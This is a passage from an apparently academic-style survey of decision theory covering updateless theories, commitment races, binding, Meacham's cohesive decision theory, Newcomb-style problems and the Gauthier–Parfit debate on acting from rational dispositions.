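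In Agent Simulates Predictor, if f(n) is small enough, the predictor has time to reproduce this early choice and respond to it. The agent therefore does best with a policy of taking one box, and it sticks to this policy even after it has worked out the forecast. The agent also pays in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, if the digit is too hard to calculate in f(n) steps.

Such an agent is stable up to a chosen amount of reasoning. Its beliefs at f(n) give it no reason to abandon its policy, and it never uses later beliefs to reconsider. But its beliefs are close to arbitrary if it stops too early, and if it stops too late it has already learned what it needed to ignore. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" and gives no principled way to choose f. In a comment, Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on the problem, argues that there can be no general solution, because an agent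 can't know which information to ignore unless it has already thought the matter through or happened to start with the right prior.

Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* suggests that some of these cases matter more than others. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent does better in its actual situation by ignoring what it has calculated, which Demski calls "all-upside" updatelessness. Counterfactual mugging involves the "mixed-upside" type, where the gain goes to a possible self that the agent no longer believes in, and whether the policy is good depends on the prior. A commenter objects that another possible self benefits in both cases, since the agent facing an empty box B gains nothing by leaving the other box. Demski largely agrees, and restates the distinction as whether ruling out possible worlds is a certain improvement or a gamble. An agent might secure the certain improvements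 by one method and treat the gambles more cautiously. It would then still sometimes want to bind itself, and Demski is willing to consider giving up reflective consistency for that reason.

Choosing a policy early also looks much like building a successor. An agent with little computing power decides which program it will run when it has more. The later program chooses its policy without using anything the weaker agent hadn't yet worked out, so it is the updateless version of that agent. It is also what the weaker agent would turn itself into, which is the definition of "son of X". For agents whose computing power grows and who can rewrite themselves, the updateless version and "son of X" seem to be the same.

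This weakens one of the main attractions of updateless theory. Judging every policy from the same prior was supposed to make the date of a rewrite irrelevant. For a limited reasoner, timing matters again, because the policy it chooses can depend on how long it has thought. If one agent chose its policy after a second's thought and another with the same evidence chose after an hour's, they could disagree about the same problem forever without either wanting to change. Someone also has to specify how the weaker agent chooses, since CDT and EDT would give it different policies.

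### Which prior, and from when?

An updateless agent is meant to honour every commitment it would have made earlier, but *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) reports that researchers in the field disagree about how much earlier. The strictest answer goes back to before the agent existed, since others may have examined its code when deciding whether to create it. At that point the agent would know only what pure reason could tell it about the universe, and perhaps not much mathematics. An early mathematical mistake might then commit it to a foolish policy forever.

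Demski and colleagues concede that a limited reasoner's prior is "terrible", since a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. An agent might instead start from a later point, when it knows the basic facts about its world. *Existing UDTs* asks why the agent wouldn't just make its commitments then, and answers that it can't think through every possible commitment at once, so it needs to make some retroactively. The paper suggests that son of EDT, which uses everything the agent knows when it rewrites itself, may do as well in practice. Relying on son of EDT means giving up on a theory that its followers keep from the beginning. It also may not help much, because an agent free to rewrite itself could do so as soon as it was switched on, when it knew almost nothing.

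DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* questions whether any earlier moment has authority over later choices. In his view, a person today and the same person tomorrow are different decision-makers with different evidence, and each should do what is best from her own perspective. He accepts that it may be worth convincing oneself of updateless theory in advance, since today's self can have reasons to influence tomorrow's. But he points out that this argument requires an earlier self who had those reasons, and nobody ever made commitments before knowing whether they would exist. This seems a strong objection to the strictest starting point, though it doesn't apply to a prior that the agent actually held last week.

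Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* states the dilemma most clearly. An agent can be sure it will never want to bind itself only if it settles everything now, by its current prior, and never revises that choice. Its later acts can still depend on what it learns, but only in ways the prior has already approved. If it leaves itself free to reconsider, some possible bet will make it regret doing so.

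### Commitment races

Committing early is more dangerous when other agents are doing the same. In the game of Chicken, each of two players can insist or yield. Suppose each gets 2 if both yield and 0 if both insist. If only one insists, she gets 3 and the other gets 1. A player who waits, and yields if the other insists, gives the other a reason to insist. The player who waits would do better to commit to insisting before the other does.

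The other player can reason the same way. Thinking about what an opponent will probably do is a way of learning about her, and a player who concludes that the opponent will insist may feel forced to yield. So each has a reason to commit before thinking very hard. If each starts out 60% confident that the other will yield, insisting is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and yielding is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so both commit to insisting and get nothing.

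Being updateless doesn't prevent this. Each player has chosen the best policy by her prior, and by that prior neither has reason to rewrite herself, even after the collision. An agent's designer also has an incentive to give its early calculation less time than would otherwise be wise, so that its policy is in place for others to respond to. Dai lists among the open problems that these races extend into "logical time", where the order that matters is which agent settles its policy first in the sequence of reasoning, rather than in physical time.

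In a comment on Soto's post, Yudkowsky says this picture doesn't match his own view. He argues that an updateless agent never has to avoid information, because learning just means responding to news as its past self would have wanted. Information shouldn't harm it unless some perverse agent punishes it for knowing things, even though doing so also hurts the punisher. Soto agrees that updateless agents can learn, but replies that each must decide in advance which facts its acts will depend on, and agents with different priors will decide differently. For example, one may refuse to respond to threats while another refuses to stop making them. Yudkowsky answers the charge that updateless agents must stay ignorant, but he doesn't explain why their priors would agree.

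A good prior might account for its own ignorance and so lead the agent to postpone most commitments. A participant in the discussion *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* agrees that this helps, but adds that "eventually your prior needs to end". The agent has to rely on its prior to judge when it knows enough to stop waiting, and the prior may be wrong about that too.

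### Settling for less than full stability

An agent can also ignore some kinds of information and respond to others. With three facts to learn, it could ignore any of eight combinations, from none to all three, and many of these are no more or less updateless than one another. This raises the question of whether there is a better way to choose one than guessing.

Demski and colleagues think that whether an updateless agent should learn from what it sees often depends on the predictor's method. In their version of counterfactual mugging, the predictor asks the agent for $10 after heads and rewards it with $100 after tails for being willing to pay. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some trial tosses first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the trial tosses it actually saw, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay unless the chance of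 heads is above 10/11. If she instead rewards the agent according to how likely it is to pay across all the trial tosses it might have seen, it should pay no matter what it saw. An updateless agent therefore acts as if it had updated unless what it does in one case affects its prospects in another. Demski and colleagues hope to find a similar result for mathematical discoveries, which would keep a bad prior from doing much harm. A construction by Sam Eisenstat lets them treat changes in a logical inductor's beliefs as observations, but they have only conjectures about how the agent should then judge the consequences of its possible responses.

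A simpler proposal, from another commenter on Soto's post, is to update on calculations but never on observations. Such an agent always has a reason to think clearly, so commitment races should end sensibly. It still pays in ordinary counterfactual mugging, but it would refuse to pay when a digit of pi replaces the coin, and it would take both boxes in Agent Simulates Predictor. The proposal's defender accepts these losses because the agent could bind itself by other means if such problems turned out to be common. Followers of EDT say the same about transparent boxes, so anyone who adopts this compromise can't reject EDT merely because its followers sometimes want to bind themselves.

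Another option is to let the early, weaker calculation keep learning, but much more slowly than the agent as a whole. The agent is then stable long enough for others to rely on its policies, but not permanently, so it can eventually correct a bad one.

Some of updateless theory's main developers have lost confidence in it. Demski wrote in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) that he suspected it was wrong in spirit and not only in detail. Dai later wrote that he was no longer sure it was even on the right track. He explained that it had looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once, and nobody knew then how long the remaining problems would stay open.

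One problem on Dai's list shows that agents can earn less than followers of a rival theory and still have no reason to switch. In a large population, 98% of agents are updateless and 2% follow CDT, and nobody can tell which are which. Random pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. The updateless agents cooperate, because nearly all their opponents are updateless too, and average 1.96, while the CDT agents defect and average 2.96. An updateless agent has no reason to switch to CDT, because the other updateless agents reason the same way and would switch too, leaving everyone with 1. But a single updateless agent that switched by accident would earn more.

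Another, more radical defence of updateless choice starts from the fact that the standard arguments for maximising expected utility, such as Dutch book arguments, are about coherence *between* decisions. An updateless agent makes only one decision, the choice of a policy, so there is no other decision for it to conflict with. On this view, its separate acts don't need to look like the pursuit of a single goal, and an agent that wants money can hand over $100 for nothing without being incoherent. But the same reasoning also removes the usual grounds for ranking policies by their expected utility.

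A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* indirectly suggests a reply. In Savage's version of expected utility theory, an "act" is anything that assigns an outcome to each state of the world, so a whole policy counts as one. An agent whose preferences among policies obey Savage's axioms will therefore rank them by expected utility, even if it chooses only once. This restores the formula for anyone who accepts the axioms as conditions on preferences among policies. It leaves open why an agent that makes only one choice should care whether its preferences among the policies it rejects obey the axioms.

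## Is it the theory's fault if its followers cannot bind themselves?

An agent who could bind herself early enough would avoid many of the losses described so far. Some philosophers conclude that the standard theories are not at fault and that the agents merely lack a useful ability. If they are right, an agent's wish to bind or replace herself is not evidence against the theory she follows. The debate began with a case that involves no predictor.

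### Satan's Apple

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that she has decided about all of them within an hour. Eve eats each slice she takes, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. Meacham adds numbers to the story. The first slice is half the apple and has utility 1/2, the second is a quarter and has utility 1/4, and so on, while expulsion lowers her utility by 10.

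- Take every slice: (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) − 10 = 1 − 10 = −9
- Take the first 100 slices and stop: just under 1
- Take nothing: 0

Suppose Eve thinks that taking the first slice won't affect which others she takes. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, she will be expelled anyway, and the first slice makes her 1/2 better off. If she is going to take only finitely many, one more won't get her expelled, so she still gains 1/2. CDT therefore recommends taking the first slice. The same reasoning applies to every later slice, so a follower of CDT takes them all and ends up with −9, as she could have foreseen.

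If Eve had to choose her whole set of slices at once, this reasoning would fail. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her choice to dressing for a party. If there are finitely many outfits, at least one is best, and if your green trousers improve every outfit, a best outfit must include them. But no set of slices is best, because Eve can improve any finite set by adding a slice. So even though each slice would improve any given set, she isn't required to take them all, and should instead pick some very large finite number.

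When the slices come one at a time, what Eve should do depends on whether she can influence her later choices. If she can bind herself, she can commit to taking only the first million. If she thinks that taking the first slice would cause her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. But if she can't bind herself and her choices don't influence one another, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is rationally required to take every slice. Resolving to stop after a million wouldn't help, because at the next slice she would be free to reconsider, and taking it would still be better than refusing it.

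To make this conclusion easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one slice for her. Adviser 37 knows that he can't affect the others, so he should take slice 37. Each adviser does his best for Eve, but together they get her expelled. An evidential theorist might object that if the advisers think alike, adviser 37's refusal would be evidence that the others will refuse too. Arntzenius and colleagues, as causal decision theorists, give this no weight. Meacham avoids the issue by stipulating that Eve treats her choices as evidentially independent, so that EDT also tells her to take each slice. Bales, in *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, finds this assumption contrived, since taking one slice would normally be strong evidence that she will take others.

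Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve's expulsion shows that she lacks the power to bind herself, not that she is irrational. They refuse to condemn her sequence of choices as a whole because people only ever face particular decisions, and in their view someone who makes each one rationally has done nothing wrong.

The ability Eve needs is demanding. Suppose she commits to stopping but still has a one in ten million chance of lapsing at each later slice, independently of the others. Over infinitely many slices, the probability that she will lapse infinitely often is 1, so she will be expelled anyway.

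### The Binding Principle

Meacham turns this verdict into a general rule, the Binding Principle, which says that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues never stated the rule, but they confirmed to him that it captures their position. The rule needs an exception for theories whose advice depends on whether the agent can bind herself. Suppose a theory told people to maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and minimise it if they can't. Its advice would be terrible only for people who can't bind themselves, but that wouldn't excuse the theory.

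Meacham distinguishes two notions of binding, extra willpower and extra options, and the verdict is true only on the second. Extra willpower can't improve the results of an Eve who strictly follows CDT, because stopping after 100 slices would violate the theory.

An agent doesn't need to bind herself if she can carry out a whole strategy in a single act. Meacham takes the tree of decisions that an agent might face and adds new acts at every branching point, one for each complete strategy. Each new act leads straight to the outcome that the strategy would have produced. Eve can then perform "Take exactly the first 100 slices" as a single act at the start. This act is worth almost 1, and CDT can recommend it like any other. Eve is never offered slice 101, so she doesn't have to turn it down.

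This is awkward for the principle. One might reasonably blame Eve's troubles on a lack of willpower, since that would be a fact about her, but extra options are part of her situation, and a theory of choice is supposed to specify what to do with the options one has.

### What the principle would excuse

If the Binding Principle were true, the main cases in which followers of EDT do badly would no longer count against EDT, because followers who could bind themselves would take only one transparent box and bet on the Yankees throughout.

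An agent who follows CDT would also benefit from being able to bind himself. In a story from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Death goes to either Damascus or Aleppo to meet a man, based on a very reliable prediction of where the man will go. In Reed Richter's version, the man starts halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat anyone still outside. Whichever city he walks towards, he grows more confident that Death is waiting there, so if he follows CDT he turns round. He spends four hours going back and forth, getting thirsty and tired, until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city. He could have predicted this, and if he had been able to bind himself, he would have chosen a city and spent those hours in a tavern.

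Both theories would also count as self-recommending, meaning that each would rank its followers' behaviour among the best. When followers cannot bind themselves, EDT ranks a strategy of taking one transparent box above what its followers do, and CDT does the same for stopping after 100 slices. Followers who could bind themselves would already get those better results. The principle would therefore remove much of the basis for the charge that these theories recommend their own replacement.

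Binding would not stop followers of CDT from losing money in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made her forecast before they were born, because they could not bind themselves in time to influence it. A follower of CDT would still take both boxes and probably get $1,000, while a follower of EDT would probably get $1,000,000. Meacham concludes that the Binding Principle would strengthen the argument that EDT is better because its followers end up richer, since the principle would excuse the losses of EDT's followers but not the loss CDT's followers suffer here.

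In that case CDT also endorses following CDT. By a causal calculation, taking one box is worth $1,000 less than taking both, however early the agent could adopt that strategy. A theory can therefore endorse itself and still leave its followers much poorer than their rivals. Anyone who values self-endorsement only as a sign that a theory's followers do well should look at their results directly.

Philosophers disagree about how much this loss matters. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) thinks we should judge a decision theory by how well agents do on average as a result of adopting it. The comparison has to begin when an agent could first adopt a theory. Greene argues that if the prediction came before the agents' birth, comparing their wealth tests whatever process produced them rather than how rationally they decide. That would answer the objection to CDT in this case, but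 not when the prediction comes later in life.

### Adding options changes the problem

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle, and his main argument compares binding with random choice. In a mixed act, an agent uses a chance device to select among ordinary acts with fixed probabilities. If the man in Gibbard and Harper's story has a coin that Death can't predict, he can toss it to choose a city and have a 50% chance of survival. Some causal theorists say that CDT's wavering in such cases is harmless because it tends to disappear once mixed acts are available. A principle for randomising that corresponded to the Binding Principle would excuse any bad result that arises only for agents who can't randomise.

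Meacham finds this implausible. The original man has two options and almost no chance of living, while the man with the coin has an even chance and infinitely many options, one for every way of dividing the probability between the cities. Good advice to the second man doesn't make up for bad advice to the first. The coin would be useful, but so would omniscience, and we don't overlook a theory's bad advice just because an omniscient person would have avoided the trouble.

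He makes the same complaint about binding. If Eve could bind herself, she would be in a different situation, and the fact that she would be fine there does not improve the theory's advice in her actual situation. Greene agrees, and adds that the story is built so that every step towards expulsion has the best effects of any available act. Someone who thinks that only the effects of acts matter should accept that rational people can be led to disaster, and need not blame their inability to bind themselves.

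Not everyone accepts Meacham's comparison as an objection. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz is somewhat sympathetic to the idea that ideally rational agents need to be able to bind themselves, and he has argued elsewhere that they also need to be able to randomise. On this view, an ideal agent has both abilities, and decision theory can assume them as it assumes coherent beliefs.

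This position is consistent, but it differs from the original verdict of Arntzenius and colleagues, who said that lacking the ability to bind oneself is *not* a failure of rationality. The position also leaves most people without advice. Meacham points out that we want to know how agents like ourselves should act, and few of us carry a device that Death can't predict. Few of us can commit perfectly either, since people can usually reconsider their resolutions.

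Schwarz's account of bound agents is more helpful to CDT. When someone who has bound herself to one-boxing reaches the boxes, she carries out her earlier plan like an automaton, without making a decision. A rational agent could therefore end up taking one box even if nobody could rationally *decide* to take one.

### A theory that acts as if bound

A defender of the Binding Principle might appeal to the idea that "ought" implies "can". Meacham accepts a version of this. If no theory could avoid a bad result without binding, then it isn't a defect in any particular theory that it fails to. But this would excuse CDT only if every theory led an unbound Eve to disaster, and he constructs one that doesn't. He calls it cohesive decision theory, and on this theory an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do at the outset:

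**Initial-credence version:** value of strategy S = Σ ic(w if S) × iu(w)

The sum runs over possible worlds w, and ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and utilities. A strategy assigns an act to every decision problem she could face, and a decision problem includes her beliefs and desires at the time as well as her options. She performs the act that the highest-value strategy assigns to her present problem. Meacham leaves open whether to read the "if" causally or evidentially, so the theory has two forms, which closely resemble updateless CDT and updateless EDT.

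Standard theories need only the agent's current credences, utilities and options. Meacham shows that a cohesive theory can work from these too, using what the agent now believes about the credences she started with:

**Current-credence version:** value of strategy S = Σ cr(ic) × [Σ ic(w if S) × u(w)]

Here cr and u are her current credences and utilities, and the outer sum runs over the initial credences she might have had. Suppose an agent in counterfactual mugging has been asked for $100. She is 60% confident that she started out thinking the coin was fair, and 40% confident that she started out certain of heads. On the evidential reading, a strategy of paying is worth $4,950 by the first set of credences and −$100 by the second. Its overall value is 0.6 × $4,950 − 0.4 × $100 = $2,930, and refusing is worth $0, so she pays.

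Neither version requires the agent to have made a plan or foreseen the problem. In Satan's Apple, stopping after 100 slices scores nearly 1 on both versions, and taking them all scores −9. Since no strategy is best, Meacham allows any that comes close enough to the upper limit of 1.

This permits Eve to stop but doesn't require her to. For every slice, some acceptable strategy involves taking it and stopping later, so Eve could take them all, one at a time, and be expelled without ever breaking the rule. Meacham acknowledges that the theory only permits stopping, whereas theories such as David Gauthier's and Edward McClennen's can forbid Eve to continue past the point where she had planned to stop. But permission is enough for his argument, because it shows that a theory can avoid CDT's requirement that she follow the ruinous sequence.

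Bales defends CDT without relying on the Binding Principle. Arguments from foreseeable loss assume that a sequence of choices is irrational if the agent could see that she would prefer the result of another sequence open to her. In Satan's Apple, every sequence has this defect, because Eve can always do better by taking a different set of slices. If no sequence can pass the test, failing it doesn't count against CDT. One might reply that only losses relative to Eve's starting point should count, so that ending with −9 would be irrational but ending with 1 would not. Bales answers that there is no good reason to single out the status quo, which people are known to overvalue.

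The objection does not need to mention the status quo. Stopping after 100 slices leaves Eve almost exactly as well off as she could possibly be, while taking them all leaves her 10 units short. Even if she has no best option, we can expect a theory to steer her away from very bad ones. Bales would also rather limit the scope of CDT than reject it over cases in which no option is best. Arntzenius and colleagues had considered excluding infinite cases from decision theory, but called this a "craven line of retreat" to be used only as a last resort.

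### Why defer to initial credences?

The natural complaint against cohesive decision theory is that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her current credences, not by credences she has abandoned. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's current credences, the complaint assumes that standard decision theory is correct. If it means doing what cohesive decision theory prescribes, a follower of that theory is already acting reasonably by her current credences. He adds that the theory takes account of what she has learned, because her current beliefs are part of the decision problem and a strategy can assign different acts to different beliefs.

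The complaint might instead be a request for reasons to believe the theory. Meacham answers that we should believe it to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice, and that in several cases it does so where standard theories fail.

His first reply shows that the complaint isn't neutral. The second leaves the theory open to cases where its own advice seems wrong, and Meacham gives two. In one, the boxes are transparent, and the evidential version of cohesive decision theory leaves a visible $1,000 behind. In the other, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy would be to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going.

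Following the first half of the best strategy harms the agent here only because she can't bind herself to carry out the rest. This is a problem for the idea that an agent should act as she would have committed herself to act, since imitating a commitment doesn't ensure that she finishes the plan, as a real commitment would. The problem arises only for agents who expect to lapse, and most work in this literature doesn't cover them.

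Meacham also considers which credences count as the initial ones. He thinks that using the first credences a person ever had would be arbitrary, since one could equally well use her last. He prefers "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence.

### Before or after the prediction?

Greene argues that an agent with no evidence can't work out what cohesive decision theory recommends. He requires such a theory to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem. The evidential version fails the second requirement because a strategy of abstaining would be evidence of not having the lesion. That leaves the causal version, but a strategy of one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box only if the agent has that strategy before the prediction. If the prediction takes place at noon on 1 July 2017, the agent must judge from her ur-priors, without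 any evidence, whether she is located before or after that time, and there may be no definite answer.

Even a definite answer might lead to the wrong choice. Let t be the probability that she is located before the prediction, and let the predictor be practically perfect. The strategy of one-boxing then compares with the strategy of two-boxing as follows:

- If she is before the prediction, one-boxing gains her $999,000.
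- If she is after it, one-boxing costs her $1,000.

One-boxing is the better strategy only if $999,000 × t is greater than $1,000 × (1 − t), that is, if t is above 0.001. Suppose she regards a million dates as equally likely and the prediction falls on the 500th. Then t is about 0.0005, and cohesive decision theory recommends taking both boxes. If the full box held only $10,000, t would have to be above 0.1. Greene objects that these details shouldn't matter, because agents whose theory recommends one box would still do best in every version.

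The objection is strong against the causal version with ur-priors, but there are ways round it. An evidential theorist doesn't need to know the date, since adopting a one-boxing strategy is good evidence about the prediction whatever the date. She would still have to address the lesion problem, perhaps by the tickle defence. A causal theorist could treat the agent's decision rule as a lasting cause of the prediction, as MacDermott and colleagues do in their updateless CDT, and ask what would follow from having a different rule. Greene suggests that functional decision theory might solve the problem, because its agents consider the output of a decision function rather than what comes later in time. That solution depends on an account of logical counterfactuals, which is still missing.

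Schwarz raises a further doubt about choosing strategies without evidence. In a problem he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she has found that the agent would take *both* boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone does best to take both boxes in the new problem, but people who would have taken one box in the original get $1,000, while those who would have taken both get $1,001,000. Schwarz argues that we can't say which disposition is more profitable until we know whether we are more likely to meet this demon or Newcomb's predictor. A commenter answers that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, as Newcomb's predictor rewards one-boxers, while demons who do the reverse are rare. Schwarz replies that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so everyday cooperation may not resemble Newcomb's problem as closely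 as it seems.

Cohesive decision theory can take both problems into account, because it evaluates one strategy for every problem at once. With perfect predictors and an agent who takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, the results are:

| What the agent would do in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's Revenge | Average if the two are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
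| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $500,500 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $501,000 |

If the agent's initial credences make the two problems equally likely, the better strategy is to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, by $500. If they make Newcomb's problem even slightly more likely, at 50.1% to 49.9%, the better strategy is to take only one. Even an agent who knows she is facing Newcomb's problem would therefore have to base her choice on how likely she would once have thought she was to meet a different demon.

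## If it is rational to adopt a disposition, is it rational to act on it?

A causal theorist can agree with cohesive decision theory about which strategy was best at the outset and still deny that an agent should follow it. She thinks it rational to turn oneself into a one-boxer before the prediction, and irrational to take one box after it. To show that she is wrong, an opponent has to get from the disposition to the act:

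1. Before the prediction, it is rational to acquire a disposition to take one box.
2. That disposition later leads the agent to take one box.
3. So taking one box is rational.

The calculations in favour of rewriting oneself establish (1), and nobody disputes (2). But (3) follows only if acts are rational when they come from a disposition it was rational to adopt. The philosopher David Gauthier, who hoped to derive morality from self-interest, defended a principle that implies this.

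### The hitchhiker

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier held that a disposition to choose is rational if the agent can expect no other disposition to bring more utility, and that an act is rational if it expresses a rational disposition. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier used this principle to argue that people who act morally towards others who share that disposition do better than people who don't. He concluded that it is rational for people to acquire the disposition, and to act on it even when cheating would be to their advantage.

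Derek Parfit published the standard example in 1984. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. The only other driver will take him home for a reward, which he can pay only when he gets there. He can't lie convincingly, and he has no way of binding himself. He cares about nothing except getting home and keeping his money. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, sets the reward at $1,000 and the value of rescue at $1,000,000, and gives the driver a 90% chance of predicting correctly whether the man would pay:

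- Disposed to pay: 0.9 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $899,100
- Disposed not to pay: 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

Once the man is home, paying costs him $1,000 and gains him nothing. Followers of both causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) would refuse, so the driver usually leaves them in the desert. As Greene points out, this is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and arriving home is like seeing that box B is full. On Gauthier's principle, the man should pay.

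A causal theorist might say that the man does as well as a rational person can. Someone who could promise sincerely would do better, but so would a talented liar. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) answers that being rational doesn't limit what a person can do in the way that lacking a talent does. The man is able to pay. Gauthier finds it troubling that, if the man's reasons come from his aims, acting on those reasons should serve his aims badly.

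### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a case in which a reward depends only on an intention. A billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You will receive any money hours before you are due to drink, and you are free to change your mind. Tomorrow afternoon, you will therefore have no reason to drink. If you know this tonight and expect to be rational tomorrow, it is hard to see how you could intend to drink the toxin.

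Kavka thought that drinking the toxin would be irrational, but Gauthier thinks you should drink it. He imagines that you could be strapped to a couch overnight, with a tube that would release the toxin into your mouth in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of your intention, the night would be well worth enduring for the $1,000,000. You could earn the same money without the bad night by simply making up your mind to drink, so Gauthier concludes that making up your mind must be rational too.

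His opponent can agree that it would be rational to decide tonight to drink the toxin, if you could, and still say that drinking it tomorrow is pointless. The couch example supports only step (1), that becoming someone who will drink the toxin is worth a lot of money. It doesn't settle whether drinking is pointless, because someone strapped to the couch makes no choice in the morning.

Greene thinks the puzzle differs importantly from Newcomb's problem because the billionaire pays for an intention, so the most profitable course is to have the intention at midnight and drop it afterwards. In Greene's view, followers of the standard theories are as likely as anyone to collect the money. This seems hasty, since a person who foresees dropping an intention may be unable to form it. If the billionaire paid for a *prediction* that you would drink, a plan to change your mind would cost you the money,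 and the case would be like the hitchhiker's.

### Rational irrationality

Parfit accepted that it can be rational to acquire a disposition, but denied that this means acting on the disposition is rational. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) returns to a case based on an idea of the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Giving in might not save them, because the robber may kill the whole family to reduce his chance of getting caught. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats are now useless and prepares to leave. Meanwhile, the man beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

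Taking the drug was rational, and on Gauthier's principle the beating and burning are rational too, because they express a disposition that was worth having. Gauthier accepts this and adds that the crazy acts help convince the robber. Parfit therefore changes the story so that the robber watches the man take the drug and knows what it does. In this version the acts do only harm, and Parfit calls them unwelcome side-effects of a useful state.

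This is a serious objection to the principle as Gauthier stated it. A narrower principle might escape it by counting an act as rational only when the agent benefited because someone expected that very act. The driver rescues the hitchhiker because he expects payment, whereas the robber doesn't care about the manuscripts.

Parfit's other main case is harder to answer. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The victim trains himself to ignore threats, reasonably expecting that the bomber will notice and give up. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the victim hands over a coconut. Acting on his disposition means refusing, and Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to keep the coconut and die. Functional decision theory (FDT) similarly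 implies that an agent should lose $1,000,000 to a mistaken blackmailer rather than pay her $1,000.

Parfit also attacks the argument behind the principle. Gauthier originally argued that, by the standard theory of self-interest, people should adopt his theory instead. Shelly Kagan objected that the two theories conflict, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's must be false. If the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what people should believe according to it. Gauthier later argued directly that people do better if they accept his view. Parfit replies that a belief can be useful without being true, as it would be if a demon rewarded everyone who believed that rational people must wear pink bow ties.

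In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier rejects the comparison with belief. Beliefs can be judged by whether they are true, however people arrive at them, but he denies that acts have a similar independent standard. On his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go best, counting the opportunities it opens up as well as the acts it selects, and the rational acts are those that such deliberation supports. Parfit and the causal theorists think that acts do have an independent standard, which is how good their effects are likely to be, judged at the time of acting. If they are right, a good way of deliberating can sometimes select a bad act, which Gauthier's view rules out.

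### Why Gauthier narrowed his principle

By 1994 Gauthier no longer thought people should carry out threats that have failed. He compares two stories about farmers. In one, a farmer's crops ripen before his neighbour's, and the neighbour will help with the harvest only if the farmer sincerely assures him of help in return. The farmer is about to retire to Florida, so returning the help would take effort and gain him nothing. In the other, the neighbour plans to stop helping to maintain their shared lane. The farmer threatens to let the lane decay, though he would rather maintain it alone than lose it.

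Gauthier now asks whether carrying out a commitment leaves the agent better off than if he had never made it:

- **Returning the help:** The farmer does worse than if he took the help and left, but better than if he had harvested alone. He should keep his word.
- **Letting the lane decay:** Without the threat, the farmer would have maintained the lane alone, which he prefers. He should not carry out the threat.

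Gauthier explains the difference by what the agent has learned. An agent whose threat fails learns that making it was a mistake, whereas the farmer who must now return his neighbour's help has learned only that his plan worked. By this test, the hitchhiker should still pay and the winner of the million should still drink the toxin, but the islander should hand over the coconut. Gauthier also concluded that his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence had gone too far.

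The new test lets later information overturn a plan, which brings back the instability that updateless theories remove. In an example from Gauthier himself, exchanging help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20% chance of being worth 0, while harvesting alone is worth 5. An unconditional promise to return the help is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 to him. But in the unlucky case, keeping the promise would leave him worse off than if he had never made it, so he can sincerely promise to help only if he is lucky. That promise is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to the neighbour, who gets 9 by not helping, so the neighbour declines and the farmer is left with 5. A follower of Gauthier's revised theory would therefore give up as much as 1.4 to bind himself to an unconditional promise. He would also refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, because once the coin has landed heads,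 being willing to pay has only cost him money.

Gauthier recovers some of these commitments by letting an agent adopt a general policy. A firm might retaliate whenever a competitor cuts prices, even if a particular retaliation costs more than it gains, as long as the policy has left the firm better off overall. But no policy could justify what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, because carrying it out would leave the agent worse off than if she had never adopted the policy. He concedes that an agent may therefore be unable to make a threat that would have saved her from disaster, and that no account of reasons can make a life look best from every point in time.

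Parfit examines three versions of the principle, which differ in when the agent assesses the disposition:

- **Version A:** It is rational to act on a disposition if, when you acquired it, you reasonably expected it to make your life go better.
- **Version B:** It is rational if you still have reason to think that acquiring it made your life go better.
- **Version C:** It is rational if you have reason to think that having it is making your life go better now.

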